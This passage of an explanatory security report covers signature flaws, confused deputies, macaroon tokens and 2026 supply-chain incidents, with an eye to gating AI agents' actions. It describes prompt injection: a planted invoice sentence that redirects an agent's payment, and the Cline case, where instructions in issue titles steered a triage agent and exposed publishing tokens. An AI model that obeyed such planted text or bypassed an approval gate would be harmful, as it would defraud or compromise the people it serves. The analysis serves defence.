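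In Sigstore, though, an attacker with one stolen identity token could choose the key. The attacker could ask Fulcio for a certificate for the public key *O*, and Fulcio would issue it because the token was genuine and no check rejected *O*. The attacker could then get a timestamp on the all-purpose signature within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. Sigstore's timestamps cover the bytes of the signature, which are the same for every file, so the attacker could attach the same certificate, signature and timestamp to a new file a year later and every check would pass.

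A stolen token would have let a thief sign malicious software for a few minutes even without the flaw, but the flaw made that access permanent. Chainguard says it reported the problem on November 22 and that Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for Go, Rust and Python the same day. Chainguard found the flaw with its own product, a scanner that uses AI models to attack running software and passes confirmed findings to human reviewers. The company has a commercial interest in publicizing the discovery, but Sigstore's public advisory covers the same flaw.

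The proof that Ed25519 is unforgeable assumes that the key pair was generated honestly, so it doesn't cover keys that an attacker has designed. Brendel and colleagues treat security against such keys as a separate property, message-bound security, which means that a signature is valid for only one message even under a malicious key. All three Ed25519 variants they compared are unforgeable, but only the one in the LibSodium library, which rejects the bad keys, is message-bound.

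Blocking only the identity point may not be enough. *Ed25519 Quirks* lists seven other points with nearly the same effect, each of which lets a ready-made signature pass for at least one message in eight. An attacker could get past that limit by trying a few values of *S*. Some versions of the verification equation multiply both sides by 8, which makes all eight points work for every message. *Taming the Many EdDSAs* (Nikolaenko, Garillot and Chalkias, 2023) had warned of exploitable inconsistencies between the standards' recommendations and Ed25519 implementations before this weakness appeared in a signature-checking system.

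Other Sigstore flaws with 2026 advisories or identifiers had nothing to do with curves:

- Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, could accept a file on the strength of a log entry that referred to something else, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* (2026).
- A JavaScript component kept only part of each unusual character in the label that states what type of content somebody signed, as Docker's *CVE-2026-48758* explains. An attacker could replace "a" with "š" in the label and the signature would still pass. The altered label is only a near copy, so the harm depends on what the receiving program does with types it doesn't recognize.
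- Docker's *CVE-2026-54787* describes a Go component that ignored the expiry date of long-lived keys, so signatures made with an expired key could still pass.

An organization that requires a valid signature before its agents can act would rely on software of this kind. Anderson requires a reference monitor to be small enough to test thoroughly, which is hard to achieve when the check involves certificates, timestamps, logs and several programming languages. Chainguard notes that neither the unusual curve point nor the timestamp design was broken on its own.

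### Whether the mathematics holds

Even a perfect verifier relies on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature with a feasible amount of computing. Sandia's unique signal doesn't need this assumption because it guards against accidents, such as a burning cable, rather than attackers. Attackers get better at mathematics, and in late 2026 AI systems were contributing to that.

Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), a Russian-language article, reports an attack from that autumn that involved no AI. It forges signatures in RSA, an older and very common scheme, without recovering the signing key. Cryptographers had assumed that a forger would first have to factor a large number into its two primes. Instead, the attacker sends a great many requests to a service that applies the key to raw data, and can then forge signatures without the service.

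The attack on 1,024-bit keys took about 2⁶⁵ operations, or some 1,380 years of work for a single processor core. The researchers spread this work over a university cluster for a few months. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) notes that keys of this size are already deprecated. Xakep gives estimates of about 90 bits of security for 2,048-bit keys and about 119 bits for 4,096-bit keys, both below the 128 bits that NIST and the US National Security Agency (NSA) require.

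The usual RSA signature formats pad a message before applying the key, and the researchers consider the attack impractical against them. Some hardware security modules, devices that many organizations buy to protect signing keys, also offer RSA without padding. Their owners would be wise to turn that option off. The work was still awaiting peer review when Xakep reported it.

In the longer term, a large enough quantum computer could forge both RSA and Ed25519 signatures, though none exists yet. NIST published replacement standards in 2024, including ML-DSA for signatures. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

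#### Anthropic's lattice result

On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography and credited the results to an unreleased Claude model. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems underlying ML-DSA and ML-KEM. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the algorithm is much slower than earlier methods at the sizes in use and beats them only at far larger sizes. Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical attack.

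MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, agreed that the result falls far short of breaking either standard. Root.cz's Slovak-language article *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* gives the panel's preliminary estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions. That estimate leaves a wide margin above 128-bit security.

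Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the panel's view that quantum security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, but nobody knows whether they could ever make it work against the sizes in use. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes ML-DSA efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

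In July, Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, that it had found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration.

#### The NSA advisory and the RSA rumor

On December 2, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the advisory referred to "discoveries" by AI companies that affect current encryption, and that several unnamed companies had privately disclosed details to the government. That same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography.

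The government hasn't said publicly what all these discoveries are. Nic Carter, an investor quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), guessed that either a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the older schemes or the NSA was worried about the lattice result. The phrase "encryption now in use" doesn't show which explanation is right, because ML-KEM is also in wide use. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* says ML-KEM already protects most of the traffic the company handles.

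The NSA's list of approved algorithms is better evidence. UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*, citing Ars Technica, reports that an appendix to the advisory names ML-DSA-87, a large version of ML-DSA, for digital signatures. The agency would be unlikely to recommend ML-DSA-87 if it knew of a practical attack. The recommendation doesn't show whether anyone has found a weakness in the older schemes.

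A separate rumor held that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces it to a November 24 blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he had heard that one or both leading labs could factor large numbers efficiently. He didn't know how much to believe it, and the comment is now struck through. An app developer posted a similar claim four days later, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard it too.

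The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, a Reuters report, says that no lab had publicly claimed such a break and that the feared breach appeared not to have happened. The largest public result it mentions is much smaller. In September, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and it didn't produce a faster way to break modern keys. A secret break remains possible, but the published evidence doesn't support one.

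#### Replacing the signatures

The new signatures are larger, but a company's gate for its agents' payments can easily handle the extra two kilobytes per approval. Cloudflare lists 64 bytes for an Ed25519 signature and 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA, which is also slightly faster to verify. A company worried about ML-DSA's reliance on lattices could use SLH-DSA, another 2024 standard, which relies on hash functions. According to Cloudflare, the most compact standardized version of SLH-DSA produces 7,856-byte signatures and takes 14,000 times as long to sign as ML-DSA. That would be a problem for a busy website, but probably acceptable for a gate that signs a few approvals an hour.

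The review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. For a signed gate, this could mean rejecting any request whose approval lacks a valid signature from each of two schemes, so a forger would have to break both. The second signature wouldn't help if the signing service approved the wrong payment, because the service would sign it under both schemes.

US federal agencies must move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk, and most others by 2035. The protection takes effect only when verifiers stop accepting the old schemes. A company that signs every approval with ML-DSA gains little if its verifier still accepts an old RSA key, because a forger who can break RSA would use that key instead. Expiry times don't solve this, since the forger can set a new one. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility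 into Sigstore* (2026) describes a setting that lets operators of Sigstore's services list the algorithms they accept, so a later deployment could accept only quantum-resistant ones.

Some verifiers are much harder to change. Many devices check the signature on their startup software against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. This protects well against tampering, but the key can become unsafe as attacks improve, and the NSA warns that the algorithms in such devices "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". In some cases the owner will have to replace the hardware.

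## Confused deputies and services that sign on request

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still get a valid one by misleading a program that is authorized to sign. Programs misused their authority in this way long before signed tokens were common. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which named the problem, describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

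### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Hardy calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. It went like this:

1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a license to write files in SYSX.
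3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL, which customers had no permission to change.
4. One customer learned that name and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

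In later versions of the story, the compiler often has permission to write the billing file because it records charges there. In Hardy's version, nobody meant the compiler to touch the billing file, BILL. Its license was for STAT and happened to cover BILL as well.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to a file in that directory. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but then the compiler would need an update whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the license.

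Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and Tymshare's to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two, so a request to open BILL under the customer's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

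### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone who is allowed in. Ordinary Unix file access works this way. A program asks for a file by name, and the request succeeds if any of the program's permissions covers it.

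The alternative is a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability to STAT, and each customer would have supplied a capability to the file where they wanted their output. A customer with no capability to BILL could not have sent output there, because the file's name alone would not have given access to it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities. He had feared that capabilities would fill up the storage, but says that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

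A signed token looks like a capability because it can name a resource and grant access to it. Miller and colleagues classify the certificates in SPKI, an older scheme of this type, as more like physical keys. The holder must choose which certificate to present, and can give copies to anyone.

Suppose an agent's runtime stores twenty tokens and automatically attaches whichever one fits the agent's request. The tool call then names only a resource, as the compiler's request did, and doesn't specify which token should authorize it. The agent therefore has ambient authority even though every token is properly signed.

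Tokens can also be copied, because they are strings of characters. An agent that can read its own token can paste it into an email if a planted instruction leads it to, which is a good reason to keep tokens out of the text the model sees. KeyKOS avoids this problem by keeping capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't write one into a text file.

### An invoice that chooses the payee

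Suppose a company gives its agent a token for paying suppliers' bills from one bank account. A $10,000 invoice arrives with an added sentence saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, followed by a fraudster's account number. The agent makes a tool call to pay that account, and the runtime attaches the token. The verifier accepts the request because it came from the agent and carries a valid token that the company issued for paying invoices.

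Hardy's remedy doesn't prevent this fraud. The Tymshare customer directed the compiler to a file he had no right to change. The fraudster, however, names his own account, and the agent sends him money from an account it is allowed to use. Both are authorized to use the accounts they name, but the agent uses its capability for the wrong purpose.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that capabilities can't stop every attack of this kind. They first define what it means for a program to be safe. For each thing the attacker wants to change, one of two conditions must hold:

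- Nothing the attacker does affects its final value.
- The attacker could have written that value directly, without the program's help.

Capabilities make a simplified version of Hardy's compiler safe by this definition. They don't stop what Rajani and colleagues call a value attack, in which the program writes to the right place but the attacker controls what it writes. Their example is SQL injection, where text someone submits to a website ends up changing its database. In the invoice case, the right place is the company's payment queue, and the attacker controls the payee.

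They also give an example in which the attacker never supplies the value. The program writes either 41 or 42, depending on a yes-or-no setting that the attacker can change. An invoice that leads an agent to pay one approved supplier instead of another would work the same way, and a search for suspicious account numbers would not detect it.

An agent is also harder to fix than a compiler. Hardy's compiler wrote the statistics at one point in its code and the debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the correct capability at each. An agent's model produces the payee from a single stream of text, and no line of code separates the manager's authority from the invoice's influence.

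The company could go further and make each approved supplier a capability. The agent would choose from references issued by the finance department and couldn't enter an account number. A new account number in an invoice would have no effect because it would have no matching reference. This would block the fraud described above, but a planted sentence could still lead the agent to pay the wrong supplier or pay the right one twice.

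### Tokens that a holder can narrow

An agent that may misuse its authority should have as little of it as possible. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced macaroons, bearer tokens that any holder can restrict further before passing them on. The name plays on web cookies, which they criticize as easy to steal and too broad in what they allow. López-Alt (2013), who formally studied the security of macaroons, says that these restrictions, called caveats, can limit who uses a token, when, where and for what purpose.

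Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short tag. Nobody without the key can feasibly produce the right tag for a new message. Unlike a digital signature, a tag requires the same secret key to make and to check.

The service that controls the bank account holds a root key *K*. It creates a macaroon with the identifier *id*, and each restriction *c* then produces a new tag from the previous one:

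- *t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)
- *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)
- *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, *c*₂)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest tag. To add a restriction, a holder uses that tag as the key to compute the next tag, without contacting the service. To remove *c*₂, the holder would need *t*₁, which cannot feasibly be computed from *t*₂. The verifier starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the final tag. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. Hacking Distributed (2014) describes a caveat as easy to add and impossible to remove.

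This holds only if the agent never had the broader token. A holder who kept a copy from before the last restriction can use that copy, so someone else has to narrow the token before the agent receives it. Compromising the verifier is also more serious than compromising one that checks digital signatures, because the verifier holds *K*, which an attacker could use to create unrestricted macaroons. López-Alt notes that the designers also outlined a certificate-based version.

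In the invoice example, a finance program could start with a broad macaroon for the bank account and add restrictions before giving it to the agent. Each one removes some misuse and leaves some:

| Restriction added | Misuse it removes | Misuse it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Payments only | Changing the account's settings | A payment of any size to anyone |
| At most $10,000 per payment | A single payment of $100,000 | Many payments of $10,000 |
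| One payment, before 5 p.m. today | Repeated payments, or use of a stolen copy tomorrow | One payment to the fraudster |
| Payee on the approved supplier list | A payment to an unlisted account | A payment to the wrong supplier, or to a fraudster who got onto the list |
| Account, amount and invoice number fixed from the company's records | Any change of payee or amount | Payment for goods that never arrived |

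The one-payment rule works only if the verifier keeps a record of used macaroons, as it does for one-time numbers.

Only the last restriction ties the token to this bill, and how well it protects the company depends on where the details come from. If the agent fills them in after reading the invoice, the planted sentence determines the restriction too, and the token narrowly authorizes a payment to the fraudster. If the company fills them in from its own records, the agent has almost nothing left to decide. That works for paying a known bill, but not for an agent that has to find the cheapest supplier.

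### Signing oracles and SolarWinds

A macaroon's holder can only reduce its authority, but a signing service creates new authority every time it signs. A company whose service signs content chosen by anyone who can reach it can accidentally create the signing oracle that cryptographers give the attacker in the forgery game.

For example, the signing service for payments might keep its key in hardware that prevents copying, but accept orders from any program on the company's internal network. Its designers assumed that only the approval screen would call it. The agent's runtime is also on that network, so it can send a payment order directly to the service and get it signed without the manager seeing it. The service is then a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It signs with the company's authority, but the caller chooses what the order contains, and nothing in the request shows whether the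 manager approved it.

Requiring callers to identify themselves would stop the agent from doing this. But an attacker who can alter what the approved caller sends doesn't need to reach the signing service. Attackers used this method to get SolarWinds, whose Orion software many organizations use to manage their networks, to sign malicious code.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyzes a program that attackers installed on a SolarWinds build server, which turns source code into a finished product. The program checked every second whether Orion was being built. If so, it first compared hashes, probably to avoid causing an error that developers would investigate. It then replaced one source file with a backdoored version, let the normal process compile it, and restored the original, so a developer who opened the file after the build would have seen nothing unusual.

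Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* concludes that the attackers probably inserted the malicious code before the final stages of the build, which included signing. The finished file therefore carried a genuine SolarWinds signature. The attackers seem to have been testing whether they could insert code since October 2019, by adding empty classes. Google Cloud says that several of the backdoored updates were signed between March and May 2020 and posted on SolarWinds' own update site.

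ReversingLabs, a security company, describes both the build system and the signing infrastructure as compromised. In the method that CrowdStrike found, the attackers changed the input to the build, and SolarWinds' usual process built and signed the result. The attackers didn't need to steal the signing key or even send a request to the signing service. Customers' signature checks passed because the file was SolarWinds' own release.

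According to SecurityWeek, only a few hundred customers appear to have received further malicious software through the backdoor. That limit came from the attackers' interest in particular targets, not from the signature.

A coding agent can be in a similar position to the attackers' program if its changes go into a build that is signed automatically. It doesn't need a key or access to the signing service, because anything it gets into the source code will carry the company's signature after the next release.

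### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers used another AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the project's account of how this exposed its release credentials. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript software, accepted a new version of Cline from anyone who presented the right bearer token, and no signing service was involved.

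The sorting agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, started work on December 21, 2025. It could run commands on its host machine, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report for it to read. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains that the title of each report went directly into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could put instructions there. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent followed his planted instructions every time.

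The agent itself could read the source code and reply to reports, but it couldn't change the code or publish a release. But its job shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files there, and the nightly job would later run them with access to the publishing tokens. Rizwan compares letting the agent run commands in this setting to letting every GitHub user run them.

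Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and published it on February 9 after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only functional change in that version was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that Cline's users hadn't asked for. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays the blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

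According to the grith.ai account, the attacker got the token by planting instructions in the title of a report. This is likely. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the nightly job between January 31 and February 3, but he calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, not a confirmed one.

Narrower tokens would have helped. Khan points out that the nightly tokens could also publish production releases. On two of the three marketplaces Cline used, a token covered all of a publisher's products. npm could restrict a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for its nightly and production versions. Khan recommends a separate package and publisher account for nightly versions, so that someone who stole a nightly token couldn't publish to ordinary users.

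Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each npm release now carries a signed statement that links it to a specific version of the source code and a specific run of the release job. A thief can no longer publish with an old token, but malicious files inside the release job could still get into a release with a genuine statement, much as the SolarWinds backdoor shipped with a genuine signature. Cline's release jobs also no longer use the shared store, which addresses that risk more directly.

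### Whether capabilities solve the problem

The conclusion of *Capability Myths Demolished* lists confused deputies among the "fatal flaws" that access-list systems have and capability systems lack. This is fair for Hardy's compiler. Under capabilities, the customer's trick would have failed entirely, because the customer would have had no way to direct the compiler to the billing file. Companies that give agents one broad login for everything still have this older problem, and capabilities would fix it.

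The claim that capabilities prevent confused deputy attacks is too strong for an agent that reads invoices. Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities stop every such attack, but those conditions effectively require that the trusted program never hold a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. A payment agent that met them couldn't make payments, and Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes".

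One proposed defense tracks where each value came from. It labels every value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write a value with an untrusted label to a protected place. A version with less overhead follows only direct copying. The full version also follows influence through decisions, such as the choice between 41 and 42, and provably stops all the attacks covered by the proposal's definition.

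Full tracking would stop the payment to the fraudster, but it would probably stop honest payments too. Anything a model writes after reading an invoice may depend on that invoice, so a cautious system would have to label every payment request as untrusted. Rajani and colleagues allow exceptions, which they call endorsement, where a trusted part of the program deliberately accepts outside influence. In their compiler example, a customer's source code legitimately affects the size of their bill. For an invoice, endorsement could mean checking the account number against the supplier list or getting a manager's approval. But the guarantee doesn't cover the endorsed step, so the company has to trust whoever or whatever performs it.

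When someone misleads an agent, then, capabilities mostly limit the loss, which can still help a great deal. For example, if a fraudster sends 100 invoices, each with an independent 1% chance of misleading the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agent has full access to an account holding 2 million dollars, a single success could empty it. If each invoice instead comes with a token for one payment of at most 10,000 dollars, the average loss is at most 10,000 dollars.

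The same approach protects software releases much less, because a single release can reach every user. Even a token limited to one release of one package within one hour would have been enough to publish the unauthorized version of Cline.

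## Stolen keys, mistaken issuers and shared signing authority

A token for one payment limits what a misled agent can spend, but it doesn't limit anyone who can issue more tokens. An attacker who controls the signing key or the organization that vouches for it can authorize whatever the verifier accepts. In the invoice example, such an attacker could send the bank a signed order without involving the agent, the invoice or the manager.

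In 2026, attackers gained or came close to gaining this kind of control at DigiCert, OpenAI, LiteLLM and Microsoft. None of these companies has attributed its incident to an AI agent. The incidents are still relevant to agents because a different part of the signing or publishing process failed in each one, and a gate for agents' actions would need most of those parts.

### Keys that attackers can use but not copy

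A company can make a signing key hard to copy by keeping it in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that generates the key internally and never releases it. Programs send the HSM a message or a hash, and it returns a signature. Someone who breaks into a payment server that uses an HSM can't copy the key and use it later from another computer. Smart cards and USB security keys work the same way.

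An attacker who takes over an approved caller can still get signatures from the HSM, because the HSM identifies callers by a password, a certificate or a network connection. If it receives only hashes, it can't distinguish a $10,000 order from a $100,000 one. At 100 signatures a second, an attacker with one hour of access could collect 360,000 signed orders. If the caller also sets the expiry times, the attacker could make those orders valid long after losing access.

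A company can reduce this risk by limiting how many signatures the HSM makes per hour and by allowing only a small, well-tested program to send it orders, each built from the company's own records. But an HSM that is always ready to sign still has what Sandia's engineers called pre-storage. A USB key that stays in a drawer until an employee plugs it in is closer to Sandia's separate component, but using one would be slow for a company that signs hundreds of payments a day.

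OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes an incident in which an attacker could have stolen a signing key. On March 31, the automated job that signed OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The job had access to OpenAI's signing certificate, including the secret key, and to its credentials for notarization, Apple's check on Mac software.

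OpenAI concluded that the malicious code probably didn't steal the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the certificate entered the job. It found no sign of misuse, but replaced the certificate anyway. The company blames the job's configuration. The job identified a component by a label that the component's owner could point to new code at any time, rather than by the hash of one exact version. It also had no minimum waiting period before accepting newly published packages.

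A hardware security module (HSM) would have ruled out the theft that OpenAI had to investigate. It wouldn't have stopped malicious code in the signing job from requesting a signature, or from changing the application before the job signed it, as the SolarWinds attackers did.

A hardware security module (HSM) would have been more useful in a second incident, because a key inside an HSM can't end up in a source code repository. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how, in May, malware on two employees' devices copied a limited amount of credential material from repositories that contained signing certificates for several of its products. OpenAI found no misuse and has not said that the certificates were among the stolen material, but it replaced them all. It had been introducing a waiting period for new packages since the March incident, but the two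 devices didn't have it yet.

### Certificates in someone else's name

An attacker doesn't need a company's signing key if a certificate authority will certify the attacker's key in the company's name. In April 2026, this happened to customers of DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* quotes the company's incident report, which gives this sequence:

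1. The attacker contacted customer support by chat and sent a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. It actually held a Windows screensaver file, a format that can run code.
2. DigiCert's defenses blocked several attempts, but the attacker took over two support computers. The company contained one within 24 hours. It missed the other for almost two weeks because the security software there was missing or not reporting.
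3. Support staff could view a customer's account as the customer saw it. They couldn't place or manage orders this way, but they could see initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved and not yet delivered.
4. An initialization code and an approved order were enough to collect the certificate, so the attacker collected them.

DigiCert revoked 60 code-signing certificates after a theft. It tied 27 of them to the attacker and revoked the other 33 as a precaution, because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. Somebody had used stolen certificates to sign Zhong Stealer, a family of malware.

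DigiCert had approved these orders before the attack, so the failure occurred at delivery. The initialization code worked like a bearer token, and a support tool displayed it. Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* says DigiCert's report gives no indication that the attacker compromised its wider certificate systems. The attacker didn't need to compromise them, because DigiCert's own equipment issued the certificates.

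The customers could have kept their own keys in excellent HSMs and still suffered this attack. A computer that checks a signature finds a certificate with the customer's name and a public key that matches the signature. It cannot detect that the matching signing key belongs to a thief.

The support tool let staff see accounts without changing them, but this restriction was also weaker than it seemed. A company that gives an AI agent "read-only" access to its systems should therefore check whether anything the agent can read would work as a credential.

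### What keyless signing relies on

The longer a certificate lasts, the longer a thief can use its stolen key. DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025) explains that the maximum lifetime fell from 39 months to 459 days in February 2026. That is still roughly 66,000 times the ten-minute lifetime of Sigstore's certificates. Developers often call Sigstore's approach keyless signing because the publisher doesn't keep the signing key after using it, which leaves no key to steal later.

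Keys still exist elsewhere in the arrangement, though, and the publisher now depends on three other parties:

- The identity provider confirms who is signing. If it confirms the wrong person, or if somebody takes over the publisher's account, an attacker can get a certificate in the publisher's name.
- The certificate authority has a long-lived signing key of its own. Anyone who controls that key can issue a certificate for any publisher.
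- The public log's operator vouches for when each signature existed. A dishonest operator could backdate an entry, so that a signature made with an expired certificate appears to be valid.

These services probably have better security staff than a small software project, but a mistake at any of them can affect every publisher that uses it. In the Sigstore flaw, for example, the certificate authority would certify a defective key.

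Automated releases use a similar arrangement in which the identity belongs to a job rather than a person. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, calls its version Trusted Publishing. The service that runs the release job gives the job a token that identifies the job's repository and workflow. PyPI checks these against the ones the project's owner registered. If they match, PyPI returns a short-lived upload token, so the project has no permanent upload password that someone could steal.

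However, malicious code inside the job can request the same token. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes malware in two unauthorized releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. On computers that installed them, the malware copied stored passwords and asked cloud and build services for new identity tokens of this type. The security firm StepSecurity cautions that nobody has confirmed whether any service issued one. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder says a build system that can request new access tokens "is itself a credential".

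According to Microsoft's account in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), someone uploaded malicious versions of the agent-framework package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI without authorization on November 17. The malicious code was in the published packages but not in Microsoft's source repository, so reviewing the repository would not have revealed it. The code ran every time Python started, even if no program used the framework.

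PyPI withdrew the first version after 31 minutes, and the attacker uploaded the second two minutes later, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The attacker could do this because removing the first version had not revoked their permission to publish. PyPI removed the second version after about eight minutes. TechRadar estimates roughly 150 downloads in total.

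The controls on who could publish had failed, but Microsoft hasn't explained how. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) found that an account created on the day of the attack could publish to agent-framework and five related projects. Its creation date makes it a likely source of the uploads, but neither PyPI nor Microsoft has released the records that would confirm this.

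SafeDep also notes that the last genuine version, 1.26.0, had no attestation (a signed statement of where a package came from). Users therefore had no cryptographic way to tell Microsoft's upload from the attacker's. Attestations would have helped only if Microsoft had attached one to every release and users' computers had rejected packages without one. A commentary in SC Media describes a similar problem with AI models, where developers have a signing standard but rarely require a valid signature before loading a model.

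### Revoking a key

A company that learns a key was stolen can revoke it by telling verifiers to stop accepting it. For a certificate, the issuing authority publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers or answers queries about individual certificates. For a bearer token, the issuing service usually deletes its record of the token.

LiteLLM makes a gateway that lets programs reach many companies' language models through one interface. According to the company's account, quoted in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file on May 27, 2026, containing a master key for the system it used to run its AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

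An attacker used it 136 days later, on October 10. The agent system contained a GitHub token that LiteLLM's agents needed only for proposing changes to its code. But the token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organization and nobody had restricted it, so it gave the attacker full control of every repository. On October 21, the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM through the company's own release process.

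LiteLLM had already tightened its release process before this attack. PyPI (2026) reports that attackers had used an exposed upload token to publish malicious versions earlier in the year, and that LiteLLM then adopted Trusted Publishing. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German-language article, adds that the company also signed its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. The attacker pointed the release process at a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm", one hyphen away from the real "BerriAI/litellm", and the process produced signed malicious packages. This attack didn't require an upload token, so removing the token through Trusted Publishing didn't prevent it.

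Even prompt revocation can leave access in place. StepSecurity warns, according to Help Net Security, that replacing stored passwords doesn't cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued. News of the revocation also has to reach verifiers. A verifier that can't reach the authority must either refuse every request, including genuine ones, or accept signatures from a key that may be stolen. A payment gate should normally refuse, since a late payment costs less than a fraudulent one. A hospital might reasonably accept the signature for a device that has to restart.

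Revocation can also disrupt legitimate users. OpenAI waited about 30 days before revoking its Mac certificate in the March incident, because immediate revocation could have stopped people from installing or first opening its genuine applications. In the meantime, it worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. A thief could still have signed an application, but Macs would have blocked it by default because it lacked Apple's approval. This temporary measure worked because Apple controlled a separate check.

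Withdrawing trust from a certificate authority would affect many more people. In an unrelated error that spring, Microsoft's antivirus software flagged some of DigiCert's root certificates as malware. Computers rely on these roots to verify all the certificates below them. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, says that Microsoft corrected the error and that computers should restore any certificates the software had removed.

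Revocation can't undo what has already happened. Taylor warns that removing the packages from PyPI didn't remove copies people had already downloaded. Likewise, a company that revokes its payment key doesn't recover money already sent.

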